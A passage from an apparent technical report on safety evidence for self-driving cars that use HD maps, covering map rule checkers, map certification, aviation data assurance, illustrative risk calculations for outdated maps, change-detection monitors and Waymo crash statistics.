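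He et al., at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, combined this method with a way to make maps without a survey vehicle. They used open data from the state of Lower Saxony. One dataset gave the centre lines of roads with their widths, lane counts and permitted directions, and another gave ground heights on a one-metre grid. Their program expanded each centre line into lanes, connected the lanes at junctions and added the heights. It then converted the map into a format that explicitly records each lane's left and right edges, and a checker tested the converted map. A large language model helped write the code for the checker's new rules, but the checker applies fixed logic, so it always gives the same answer for the same map.

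The researchers checked real maps from Hannover, Braunschweig, Goslar and Hildesheim. They also planted 30 defects in copies of one Braunschweig map.

| Rule | Real maps checked | Violations found | Defects planted | Planted defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every boundary point has a height | 45 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No lane leads into itself | 45 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Every boundary has at least two different points | 45 | 0 | None | – |
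| Turning radius stays above 10 metres | 13 | 0 | None | – |
| Lanes are not unrealistically narrow | Only the Braunschweig map | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The checker raised no false alarms, but these results are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers planted no defects for the turning-radius rule or the two-point rule, so the experiment does not show that either would catch a violation. The defects they did plant were exactly the faults the rules describe. The mapping program also fills in missing heights as it goes, so a clean result on heights is expected.

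He and colleagues present their work as a feasibility study. The maps can be no more accurate than the public data, and the program has to guess details the data lacks, such as a lane count. Converting the map before checking it may affect the outcome. All the sites were urban, and the turning-radius rule comes from a German design guideline. Such a rule can flag a correct map as wrong, because an old street may have a tighter bend than the guideline allows.

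Rule checks have a more basic limit, which better data would not remove. They provide evidence only that the map is consistent. The March map of the junction would still pass all five rules in May, because a lane that runs straight on is well-formed. A missing stop sign breaks no rule either, unless another entry, such as a stop line, implies that there should be one. The checks are still worth running on every release because they take little effort and cover the whole map.

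### What "certified map" can mean

A supplier that calls its map certified may be making any of three very different claims: that an assessor approved the company's working methods, that a software tool is fit for its task, or that somebody compared the data with the road.

Assessments of working methods in the car industry often use ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, which grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Assessors of a development process look at evidence such as plans, reviews, test records and how changes are handled. Carmakers often want an ASIL for the map itself, but Demuynck (2020), writing for TomTom in *How do HD maps extend the vision of autonomous vehicles?*, said the standard's definitions rule this out because map data is always at least a few minutes old.

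TomTom stands to benefit from that reading, but it fits the scope of ISO 26262, which Kuhn summarises as hardware or software that does not work as specified. The software that stores the map in the car and checks its signature can fail in this way, so it can have an ASIL. An outdated lane entry falls under ISO 21448 instead, because nothing has malfunctioned.

Kuhn also outlined a chapter on HD maps for ISO TS 5083, a technical specification on automated driving that was then in draft. The chapter focuses on "reliable map attributes", the entries that significantly affect safety or whether the system can operate, and separates detectable attributes from non-detectable ones. This distinction gives developers a reason to verify an unsigned speed limit, which no camera can read, more thoroughly than a large sign.

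Tool qualification involves assessing whether a program could introduce or miss an error, and whether a later step would catch it. A qualified kerb extractor comes with evidence that it works as specified on the kinds of scans its developers tested, but it can still miss a kerb that a lorry hid from the survey vehicle.

Verified data is the only evidence about a map that concerns particular entries. For example, someone compares the mapped lanes at a named junction with the road on a given date and records the method and result. Elektrobit and TomTom describe a related practice in which the map lists roads that a system has tested and approved. An outside body can also check the map. Shanghai's planning and natural resources bureau (2022) had the city's surveying-quality station carry out technical reviews of HD maps for trials, under surveying and map-management law.

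Published certificates from HERE (2026) and the Chinese mapping company NavInfo concern how the companies work. For comparison, the table also includes the suppliers Baidu Apollo (2025), which develops driverless cars, and Geespace, a Geely group company that supplies satellite positioning. Geespace received its certificates from the certification company Bureau Veritas (2022).

| Company | Certificate or assessment | What it covers |
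|---|---|---|
| HERE | ISO 9001 | The company's quality management system |
| HERE | ISO/IEC 27001, 27701 and 42001 | Management of information security, privacy and AI |
| NavInfo | Automotive SPICE, capability level 3 | The development processes behind its HD map products and tools |
| Baidu Apollo | ISO 26262, ASIL D | A software framework called VOS SYS |
| Geespace | ISO 26262, ASIL D, process certificate | The development process for its vehicle software |
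| Geespace | IEC 61508, SIL 2, product certificate | The positioning service |
| Geespace | ISO 26262, ASIL B, product certificate | The software kit that vehicles use with the service |

None of these certificates covers the content of a road map, and HERE's list has no ISO 26262 entry. NavInfo wrote that its assessment "fully demonstrates the quality" of its HD maps, but this claim is too strong because Automotive SPICE rates how capably a company runs its development processes. Level 3 means roughly that the company follows a defined standard process across its projects.

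A process certificate may be good evidence that errors are rare, but it cannot show that a particular road segment is mapped correctly. If a well-run process leaves one entry in 100,000 wrong, a city map with a million entries would contain about ten errors, and the certificate would not show where they are. Even a flawless process can only ensure that the map was correct on the survey date. To rely on a particular segment, a safety case therefore also needs the survey date and the results of the checks on that segment.

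### How aviation certifies stored data

Aircraft have relied on stored navigation databases since the 1970s. According to *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency had no means of overseeing them until 2005. The guidance, which the FAA lists as active, relies on RTCA DO-200B, a standard for processing aeronautical data whose European equivalent is EUROCAE ED-76A. EUROCAE published a newer edition, ED-76B, as *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* in June 2024. The consultancy AFuzion describes the American equivalent, DO-200C, as adding an assurance level called 2B.

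The FAA certifies a supplier's process by evaluating its data requirements and procedures, and issues a letter of acceptance if they meet the standard. In April 2023, for example, it accepted the procedures that Boeing Digital Aviation Solutions used to process data for a database in XML format (FAA, 2023). It issued a Type 1 letter, which does not establish that the data suits any particular aircraft equipment. A Type 2 letter establishes this for the equipment it lists. The FAA accepts processes so that airlines can load new data without a new design approval for every update.

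In return, the supplier has to report confirmed safety-related errors to its customers and the FAA within 72 hours, audit itself against every objective at least once a year, and send a statement with each database that lists known deviations from the agreed requirements. The aircraft's operator remains responsible for deciding whether the data is good enough for its intended use.

The amount of checking depends on the harm a wrong item could cause. The edition of the international rules that Kosovo adopted has three classes, each with a target for the probability of error. The last column below gives the calculated number of randomly chosen items a checker would have to examine, finding no errors, to support the target at 95% confidence.

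| Class | Chance that using a corrupted item puts the aircraft at severe risk | Target error probability | Error-free sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million | About 300 million |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If each item is wrong with probability p, then n items are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. For an error rate of 10⁻⁸, that means about 300 million items. No checker could sample that many critical items, which is why EUROCONTROL argues that such small error rates call for a qualitative method like the one used for safety-related software. The targets therefore set how strict the procedures must be, and nobody has to measure the rates. The numbers come from an older text, and ICAO,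 the UN aviation agency that issues the rules, revised the definitions relating to integrity classification in its Amendment 37.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, assigns a class to each data item. Its catalogue lists an airport's reference point as routine data, accurate to 30 metres, and the difference between magnetic and true north there as essential data, accurate to one degree.

### What transfers to roads

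Developers of driverless cars could adopt much of this. They could class each type of map entry by what the car would do if an entry were wrong, much as the draft chapter on reliable map attributes does, and require independent checks on the types whose errors are most dangerous. A release statement listing known gaps would help whoever writes the safety case. So would traceability, which aviation requires so that a supplier can find the cause of an error and warn the affected users. But the 72-hour limit on reporting errors would need to be much shorter, since a fleet might pass the altered junction hundreds of times in three days.

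The probability targets transfer less well because they describe data corruption, and the outdated lane entry is not corrupt. Aviation also has more people who can catch a data error before it leads to an accident, whereas a driverless car has no pilot to question the map. EUROCONTROL notes that incidents and accidents rarely result from erroneous data alone, though inconsistent data contributed to the pilots' confusion before American Airlines Flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995.

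International aviation rules distinguish surveyed points, such as the end of a runway, from declared points, such as the corners of an airspace boundary. Governments define where declared points are, so physical changes cannot make the official record outdated, as they can with the recorded position of a kerb. Most entries in a road map are surveyed, because they record physical features such as painted lanes. Speed limits are closer to declared data because they depend on law, so an official feed of them could be authoritative in a way that a feed of kerb positions could not.

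The greatest difference is in the source data. Each country must provide aeronautical information for its territory that is adequate, timely and of the required quality, and remains responsible for what it publishes. It announces significant changes in advance, and they take effect on common dates. Under the FAA's guidance, a data supplier does not have to revalidate an entry taken from the official publication, although the FAA recommends checking it where possible.

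Developers of self-driving cars have no such starting point. Many highway authorities publish notices of roadworks, but no official body maintains a complete record of lanes and kerbs, takes responsibility for its accuracy, and announces every change before it happens. The developer therefore has to validate the road data itself, through surveys and reports from its own cars. With a better feed of planned works, it would have known about the junction in May, but somebody would still have had to measure the kerb, because crews do not always build exactly to the drawing.

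## Estimating and limiting the risk from a wrong or outdated map

Even if every entry in the March map was right, the developer still needs to know how much risk the map adds by May. Two rough calculations help estimate this, one for streets that have changed since the survey, like the altered junction, and one for small position errors on unchanged streets. The inputs are illustrative unless the text names a source.

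### How often a car meets a changed street

Suppose that changes serious enough to affect safety occur at random, at a rate of r per kilometre of street per year. The chance that a given kilometre has had at least one such change after t years is 1 − e^(−rt). With r = 0.02, or one such change per kilometre every 50 years on average, that chance is about 2% after a year and 0.17% after a month.

If the developer refreshes the whole map monthly, the map is half a month old on average, and the average chance that a kilometre has changed is about 0.083%. A car that drives 30 kilometres in an hour then meets 0.025 changed kilometres per hour, or one every 40 hours. To estimate the crash rate, the developer also needs the share of changes that the runtime monitor misses and the share of missed changes that end in a crash. If the monitor misses 1 change in 1,000 and 1 miss in 100 causes a crash,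 the rate is 0.025 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, or one crash in 4 million hours of driving.

The best public check on r is *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021), which is fairly old. It used five months of data from the fleet of Argo AI, a former self-driving company, to estimate how often city streets change. Lambert and Hays divided each city into squares 30 metres wide. Among squares the fleet had visited at least five times, 0.68% in Pittsburgh and 0.07% in Palo Alto had a lane or crosswalk change in that period. A kilometre of street crosses about 33 squares, so these figures are equivalent to roughly 0.54 and 0.06 changes per kilometre per year, both well above 0.02.

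The illustrative rate may still be reasonable, since many repainted lines endanger nobody. It would mean that about 1 change in 27 is dangerous in Pittsburgh and 1 in 3 in Palo Alto. The conversion also counts a long repainted lane once for every square it crosses. But Lambert and Hays counted only permanent changes on surface streets and left out roadworks, which they say are far more frequent.

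They also estimated that, at any given moment, a car had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being in a square whose map was out of date. At 30 km/h, this means about 0.055 encounters with such squares per hour, roughly twice the illustrative figure, though the rate depends on how quickly Argo AI updated its maps.

| Assumptions | Changed places met per hour | Changes the monitor misses | Crashes per hour |
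|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly refresh, strong monitor | 0.025 | 0.1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Monthly refresh, weaker monitor | 0.025 | 5% | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Daily refresh, weaker monitor | 0.0008 | 5% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lambert and Hays' encounter rate, weaker monitor | 0.055 | 5% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Raising the miss rate from 0.1% to 5% multiplies the estimate by 50, to one crash in 80,000 hours. Refreshing the map daily reverses most of that increase without any improvement to the monitor. But Lambert and Hays point out that dedicated mapping vehicles cannot cover a city often enough to keep its map current, so the driverless cars would have to provide the daily refresh.

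### What fleet reports can remove

If a fleet passes a street 200 times a day and a crew alters that street at a random point in the month, the fleet will pass it about 3,000 times on average before the next refresh. With a 5% miss rate, about 150 of those passes will happen without a warning.

Suppose that the first car to detect the change reports it, and that the operator warns the other cars within an hour. On average, 0.05 cars miss the change before the first detection. About eight more cars pass during the next hour, and on average 0.4 of them miss it. The number of passes that miss the change falls from 150 to about 0.5, and the crash estimate falls in proportion, from 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

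This result depends heavily on the misses being random from one car to the next, but all the cars run the same release and share its weaknesses. Suppose the 5% consists of one altered street in 20 where the new kerb is the same colour as the road and no car can detect it. Every car then misses that change on all 3,000 passes, so the average is still 150 unwarned passes per change and reporting removes none of them. If cars never detect 1% of changes and miss the rest only at random, about 30 unwarned passes remain, and reporting cuts the risk by a factor of five rather than 300. A developer can find out which case applies by driving several cars past the same altered street several times, which takes less effort than most other tests in a safety case.

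Reports can also be wrong, so the operator needs a rule for how many to wait for. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Alibaba logistics company CaiNiao and Beijing Normal University, describes a cloud service that merges the maps several cars have drawn and gives less weight to the uncertain parts of each. On straight roads, the merged map scored 45.6 out of 100 after two passes and 57.6 after three. That test used only 15 recordings. The system also cannot yet tell a lasting change from something that temporarily blocks the view, such as a parked lorry, so it relies on data from later passes to outweigh the mistake.

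On the street with 200 passes a day, three confirmations take about 20 minutes. On a street with two passes a day, they take a day and a half. It therefore makes sense to warn other cars to slow down after the first report, but to wait for more reports before editing the map. Editing is a separate problem, and *SceneEdited* (2025) notes that most research locates changes without going on to correct the map. Its benchmark covers 73 kilometres of driving and uses artificial changes.

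### How much room a car has in its lane

The second calculation concerns a street that matches its map. A car 2.1 metres wide in the middle of a 3.0-metre lane has 0.45 metres on each side. The map may place the lane slightly wrongly, localisation may place the car slightly wrongly on the map, and the steering may not hold the planned path exactly. Suppose these errors have standard deviations of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08 metres. If they are independent, their squares add:

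√(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.08²) = 0.137 metres, or about 0.14.

The margin of 0.45 metres is then about 3.3 standard deviations. If the combined error follows a normal distribution, the car will be over the edge of its lane about 1 time in 900. A target of 1 in 100 million would require 5.73 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the combined error would have to shrink to 0.079 metres. The steering error alone is larger than that, so even a perfect map with perfect localisation would not reach the target.

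The developer can instead use a narrower car or keep to wider lanes. A car 1.85 metres wide, the width of a mid-size saloon, would have a margin of 4.2 standard deviations in the same lane. The original car in a 3.6-metre lane would have a margin of about 5.5. This is a good reason for the ODD to state a minimum lane width for each vehicle.

### Alert limits, protection levels and integrity risk

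The target of 1 in 100 million comes from aviation practice. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, all then at Ford, adapted it to cars using three terms:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that the system can tolerate, and it follows from the shape of the lane and the vehicle.
- The protection level is the system's own running estimate of how large its position error could be at that moment.
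- The integrity risk is the probability that the true error exceeds the protection level, so that the car acts on a position that is worse than its software has calculated.

Suppose the alert limit is 0.29 metres. If the protection level is 0.20, the car can continue. If it rises to 0.40, perhaps because a row of lorries hides the buildings, localisation is unavailable and the car needs its fallback. The dangerous case is a protection level of 0.20 with a true error of 0.35, because nothing prompts the car to slow down. A safety case therefore has to show that the protection level reliably bounds the true error, which is harder than showing that the average error is small.

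Reid and colleagues derived their target for integrity risk as follows:

1. They took the death rate of American commercial aviation in 2010–2015, 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per vehicle-mile, as the goal for roads, where the rate in 2016 was 1.18 × 10⁻⁸. This gave about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile.
2. They assumed that 1 failure in 100 leads to a fatal crash, which allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile.
3. They split this equally between the vehicle's ordinary parts and the driving system, so each gets 10⁻⁸.
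4. They gave localisation a tenth of the driving system's share, 10⁻⁹ per mile, because its errors pass into planning and control.
5. They converted miles to hours at speeds between 10 and 85 mph, and adopted 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

Several of these steps are judgements. The Ford researchers describe their goal as a hundredfold improvement, but the two death rates differ by a factor of about 47. The conversion in the last step gives a range from 10⁻⁸ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the researchers chose the strict end, which also matches the car industry's figure for ASIL D. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which deals with driver-assistance systems, sets a weaker target of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Meeting that target would still require about 4.9 standard deviations, so the car in the 3.0-metre lane would miss it too.

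The alert limit depends on the dimensions of the car and the road. A long car needs more width on a bend because it cuts the corner. Reid and colleagues calculated that a car 5.8 metres long and 2.1 metres wide, in a 3.0-metre lane with a radius of 20 metres, has only 0.33 metres to spare on each side, compared with 0.45 metres on a straight. A heading error of half a degree uses up about 0.05 metres, leaving 0.29 metres after rounding, which is the alert limit for local roads. If errors are normally distributed, this limit corresponds to an error below 0.10 metres 95% of the time.

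These limits leave no allowance for steering error, so they are more lenient than the full calculation. They also apply to the car's position relative to the map, and Reid and colleagues note that the map's own error adds to the position error as a sum of squares, as above. The 2022 paper on driver assistance divides the total budget equally between map and localisation. If the developer of the car in the 3.0-metre lane divided the square of 0.079 metres equally among steering, localisation and map errors, each would get about 0.045 metres.

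The assumption that errors are normally distributed is the weakest part of both calculations, because the target depends entirely on very rare errors. If localisation matches the wrong row of lamp posts once in 10,000 times and puts the car half a metre out, the chance of leaving the lane is at least 1 in 10,000, however precise the system is otherwise. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) describes how aviation engineers handle this by overbounding, which replaces the measured error distribution with a wider one meant to cover the rare cases. How useful this is for cars depends on whether engineers have seen enough rare cases to know how wide to make the distribution. Reid and colleagues accept that road testing alone cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁸ per hour, because a test fleet of reasonable size might need decades.

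The figure of 5.73 standard deviations is based on one draw from the error distribution per hour. If the error changes enough to count as a new draw every minute, it has 60 chances an hour to exceed the car's limit, and the requirement rises to about 6.4 standard deviations.

An outdated map breaks the lateral calculation in a different way. Suppose a crew repaints the lane 0.30 metres to the left. The car still aims for the old centre, so its right-hand margin drops to 0.15 metres, or about 1.1 standard deviations. It will cross the new line roughly 14% of the time, even though the localisation protection level may remain excellent throughout.

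Outdated map entries can also make localisation less accurate. This matters little when the car matches a dense lidar scan, but it matters more for some cheaper systems that use cameras to match a few lane lines and crosswalks. Du and colleagues tested such a system on the streets that Lambert and Hays recorded. When the system rejected outdated entries before computing its position, the mean sideways error fell from 0.163 to 0.125 metres. Even then, the error exceeded 0.256 metres a tenth of the time, which is far from staying within 0.10 metres 95% of the time.

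### How a runtime monitor decides

A runtime monitor for the map works through a sequence like this one:

1. It takes the car's estimated position and lists the map features that the sensors should be able to detect from there. Lambert and Hays did this with lidar, dropping any mapped line that lay behind a nearer object.
2. It detects kerbs, lines and signs in the live sensor data.
3. It pairs the two lists, measures how far apart each pair is, and notes features that appear on only one list.
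4. It combines the results from several frames into a score, because a single frame may be wrong.
5. It compares the score with a threshold.
6. If the score is above the threshold, the car stops relying on the affected entries and slows to a speed at which its sensors are enough. If no safe path remains, it stops, and in either case it reports the place to the fleet.

The threshold determines how many changes the monitor misses and how often it stops the car unnecessarily. *FOCUS* (2026), which tested a simulated inspection robot in two simulated warehouses, chooses it sensibly. Its score compares the probability that a mapped object has changed with the probability that it is still there. *FOCUS* ran the system where nothing had changed, recorded the highest score each object reached, and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores, chosen according to the acceptable rate of false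 alarms.

On a street with 100 mapped objects per kilometre, a threshold that 1% of unchanged objects exceed would give one false alarm per kilometre. To reduce that to one per 100 kilometres, only 1 in 10,000 unchanged objects can exceed the threshold, so the developer needs calibration data on many times 10,000 unchanged objects to set it. This procedure controls the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed changes, which the developer has to measure separately on streets that have changed.

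*Online Geometric Change Detection via Scene Decomposition* (2026) reports the share of real changes each method found and its number of false detections, and finds that the low thresholds all detected the real changes. But one of its datasets has only four changes, and finding all four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a system that misses about half of real changes.

Position error also limits what any threshold can achieve. The monitor compares a sensed kerb with a mapped one, so errors in both the map and localisation affect the comparison. With the illustrative values of 0.05 and 0.10 metres, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.11 metres even when nothing has moved. A threshold of three standard deviations, which still gives about 1 false alarm in 370 comparisons, ignores any shift below 0.34 metres. The repainted lane's 0.30-metre shift would therefore go unnoticed, although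 it uses up two-thirds of the car's margin. *LoDA* (2026) similarly discounts differences between 2023 and 2025 surveys of Subiaco that are too small for the survey data to support. This suppresses false changes due to misalignment, which is useful for updating a map, but a car in a narrow lane also needs to detect some of the small shifts.

The monitor has little time to gather evidence. Under the earlier assumptions, a car at 30 km/h needs about 9.4 metres to stop and detects a 10-centimetre kerb at 15 metres. The car covers the 5.6 metres to spare in 0.67 seconds, which is all the time the monitor has. A system that runs ten times a second gets six frames in that time, and one that runs four times a second gets two or three. Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the monitor more frames.

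### How well change detection works on real streets

To collect real map changes, Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of Argo AI's driving in six American cities and had three separate panels of people find, confirm and describe them. The public dataset has 1,043 recordings averaging 54 seconds, and just over 200 of them contain real changes. These were too few for training, so they trained their networks on unchanged streets and altered the maps, for instance by deleting a crosswalk or adding a cycle lane.

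Lambert and Hays' best network correctly judged whether the map matched the street 84% of the time on artificial changes and 73% of the time on real ones, where guessing would score 50%. On the real streets it caught 72% of the changed frames and correctly passed 74% of the unchanged ones. If a car at 30 km/h ran such a check every 5 metres, it would raise about 1,600 false alarms an hour. Based on their estimate of how rare outdated squares are, only about 1 alarm in 6,500 would be real. Their unchanged test frames come from recordings made around real changes, so ordinary streets might be easier, and a monitor that combined several frames would do better. Still, they concluded that such a network was far from accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

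They also trained a network on the map alone, without any sensor data, so it could not know what the street looked like. It scored 84% on artificial changes and 54% on real ones. It had evidently learned to recognise maps that a program had altered, so a good score on artificial changes may partly measure that ability. *M3TR* gives a related reason for the gap, which is that most artificial changes are not logically consistent with the accompanying sensor data.

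In 2025, two groups tested systems on the same real changes. Du and colleagues tested whether their system could detect added and deleted crosswalks. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025), in *ArgoTweak*, tested a wider range of changes, using training maps edited by hand to resemble real alterations. The scores below are the share of cases that each system classified correctly.

| Experiment | Changes tested | Changed cases | Unchanged cases | Mean |
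|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Hays, best network | Lanes and crosswalks | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Lambert and Hays' method, as Du and colleagues report it | Crosswalks | 40.0% | 68.2% | 54.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Crosswalks | 48.9% | 66.0% | 57.4% |
| Wild and colleagues, network trained on all types of change | Lanes and crosswalks | Not given | Not given | 70.5% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Du and colleagues' system missed just over half of the changed scenes, although they call its performance robust. At the first row's 72% detection rate, the estimated crash rate with a monthly refresh would be 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 280 times the estimate with the strong monitor.

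The 2025 systems used only cameras, while companies that run driverless fleets have lidar and far more data, so their monitors may be much better. A developer that claims this needs its own evidence. By the same calculation as for aviation data, showing a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 real changes without a miss. The public dataset has only about 200, so even a monitor that missed none of them could be shown only to have a miss rate below about 1.5%.

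### Detectors that take the map as input

Many recent networks take the stored map as an input along with the camera images and produce a corrected map, so a monitor built on them is not independent of the map it checks. Using the stored map improves their average performance, but a monitor must work well in the few places where that map is wrong.

Wild and colleagues, at KTH in Stockholm and the truck maker TRATON, scored changed and unchanged map elements separately. Their measure runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a network for finding each lane or crosswalk and placing it accurately. A network without any stored map scored 39.4, and one with an outdated map scored 77.7. A version that also had to mark which elements had changed scored 79.0 on unchanged elements and 14.7 on changed ones. Part of that difference is due to strict scoring, which counted an element only if the network also labelled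 it correctly as changed or unchanged. But much of the map's benefit seems to come from the network repeating entries that were already right. The average score does not reveal this because most elements do not change.

Training on realistic alterations helped with detection. A network trained on changes made by a script did 36.0 points worse at detecting real changes than scripted ones, but the drop was only 3.5 points when it was trained on hand-edited maps. Nuro, an American developer of driverless vehicles, had already found this problem at a larger scale. *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models* (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested networks against changes from several years of the company's driving and concluded that a substantial gap between artificial and real changes limits how useful such networks are.

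*Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng et al., 2025) measured how much a network depends on its map by taking the map away. A version trained only with a map present scored 82.9 with the map and 16.6 without it, so it had learned very little about drawing a road from its cameras. Another version was trained with no prior information in half of the examples, the network's own earlier output in 30%, and both that output and the map in 20%. It scored 80.9 with the map and 74.0 without. For a safety case, losing two points when the map is good is clearly worth gaining 57 when it is missing.

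A plausible wrong map is harder to cope with than a missing one, so Peng and colleagues also tested the mixed version with incorrect maps. When they displaced the whole map by up to 9 metres, the score fell to 74.6, about the same as with no map. They then mirrored the map, which produced a normal-looking but wrong road layout. In the example they show, the network's output followed the true road. They present this as a stress test on an artificial substitute for outdated maps and do not claim that it establishes robustness on real streets. A mirrored map disagrees with the cameras nearly everywhere, whereas the map of the altered junction is wrong about only one kerb. The second case is probably harder, because a network is more likely to rely on a map that is otherwise correct.

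Map errors also affect predictions of other vehicles' paths. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) points out that most prediction software represents drivers' behaviour as uncertain but treats the map as certain, so when the map is wrong, its forecasts are both wrong and overconfident.

For these reasons a developer should not multiply miss rates together without showing that the misses are independent. Suppose a camera detector with no map input misses 5% of changes and a lidar detector misses 2%. If they fail independently, both miss the same change 1 time in 1,000, and a developer might get the strong monitor's figure this way. Now suppose each detector's miss rate stays the same, but in 1% of cases something makes both miss the change, such as a lorry parked in front of the new kerb. The two together then miss about 1 change in 100, and the crash estimate rises tenfold.

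The last factor in the crash calculation, that 1 missed change in 100 causes a crash, has the same weakness because it treats the missed changes as a random sample. If the monitor fails to notice a low grey kerb, the car's obstacle detection is likely to miss it too. If half of the missed changes led to a crash, the estimate for the strong monitor would be 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same as for the weak one.

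### Reducing the risk without a better detector

The calculations suggest that a developer should keep at least one detector that never receives the stored map, and should measure its miss rate on changed streets with several cars and in several kinds of light. If that rate is high, the most dependable remedy is to reduce how often cars encounter changed streets.

The rate of 0.02 changes per kilometre per year is an average, and on a street with a permit for kerb works next Tuesday, a change is close to certain. The operator can use notices of planned works to take such streets out of its routes from the start date until a car with a safety driver has surveyed them again. If notices covered half of all dangerous changes, this would halve every estimate in the first table. An office may file a notice late or a crew may start early, but neither becomes more likely because the new kerb is grey.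 A developer can therefore reasonably treat failures of notices as independent of what the car detects, which is true of few other safeguards. Notices do not help with unannounced work, and they help only if the car acts on them, which Waymo's cars failed to do at the closed freeway ramps.

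## Showing that tests and trained models apply to the place of deployment

A developer measures crash rates and miss rates on particular streets, and the safety case then applies them to untested streets. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much the two sets of streets differ. For a car that uses a stored map, it also depends on whether the tests included places where the map was wrong. Tests on correctly mapped streets provide no evidence about how the car handles a junction that has changed since it was mapped.

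### What miles without a failure show

The calculation that gave the sample sizes for aviation data also works for miles driven. If failures occur at a constant rate and a fleet has driven n miles without one, its failure rate is below 3/n per mile with 95% confidence, or more exactly 2.996/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the American rate they used as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough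 evidence about deaths and injuries.

One fleet has now driven almost that far. By June 2026 Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
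| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and traffic volumes from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. It raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. It also weights each part of a city by the miles its own cars drove there, since dense districts have more crashes.

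A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found similar results in insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports.

These are strong results for the places and conditions they cover. The crash comparison leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand. Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for deaths because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. It also pools data from different software releases, whereas the 3/n rule assumes a constant rate. Miles driven with earlier releases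 count as evidence for a new one only if the developer can argue that the changes made nothing worse.

The record does include some evidence about kerbs. Hitting a kerb would normally count as a single-vehicle crash, and Waymo's cars had no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag opened, where human drivers would have had about 54. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such crashes is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Many kerb strikes are too gentle to open an airbag, though, and the total does not separate streets that matched the map from streets that had changed. A developer that wants to show that its cars handle changed streets has to find their encounters with such streets in its logs and count them.

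### Moving a crash rate to another city

Waymo's figures allow a rough test of how well a safety record transfers from one area to another. In the four areas other than Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in Los Angeles have 2.49 per million miles, so the same reduction there would give a rate of about 0.37. The actual rate was 0.86, more than twice as high, although still 65% below the human rate. The cars' average rate in the other four areas, 0.61, would have been a closer prediction, but also too low.

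A different mix of roads can produce this kind of error even if the car drives equally well on each type of road in both cities. In this illustrative example, a fleet has driven 20 million miles in its home city:

| Type of road | Miles driven | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | Share of miles, home city | Share of miles, new city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet residential grid | 14 million | 4 | 0.29 | 70% | 30% |
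| Dense centre | 5 million | 6 | 1.2 | 25% | 30% |
| Fast multi-lane roads | 1 million | 3 | 3.0 | 5% | 40% |

The fleet has had 13 crashes in 20 million miles, or 0.65 per million miles. Weighting the crash rates by the new city's mix of driving gives an expected rate of 0.3 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 3.0, or about 1.65 per million miles, which is 2.5 times as high.

The new figure is also much less certain. Most of it comes from the crash rate on fast roads, where the fleet has driven only a million miles and had three crashes. At 95% confidence, the true rate there could be as high as 7.75 crashes per million miles, which would raise the new city's figure to about 3.5. Another million miles on fast roads would reduce this uncertainty far more than another 14 million on quiet roads, so a service that plans to expand should choose its test roads based on the roads in the next city.

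The calculation also assumes that a fast road in one city is like a fast road in another. The new city may have different lane markings or kerbs, and it will have a new map from a new survey. The old crash rate does not reflect errors in that map.

### Covering the operating conditions

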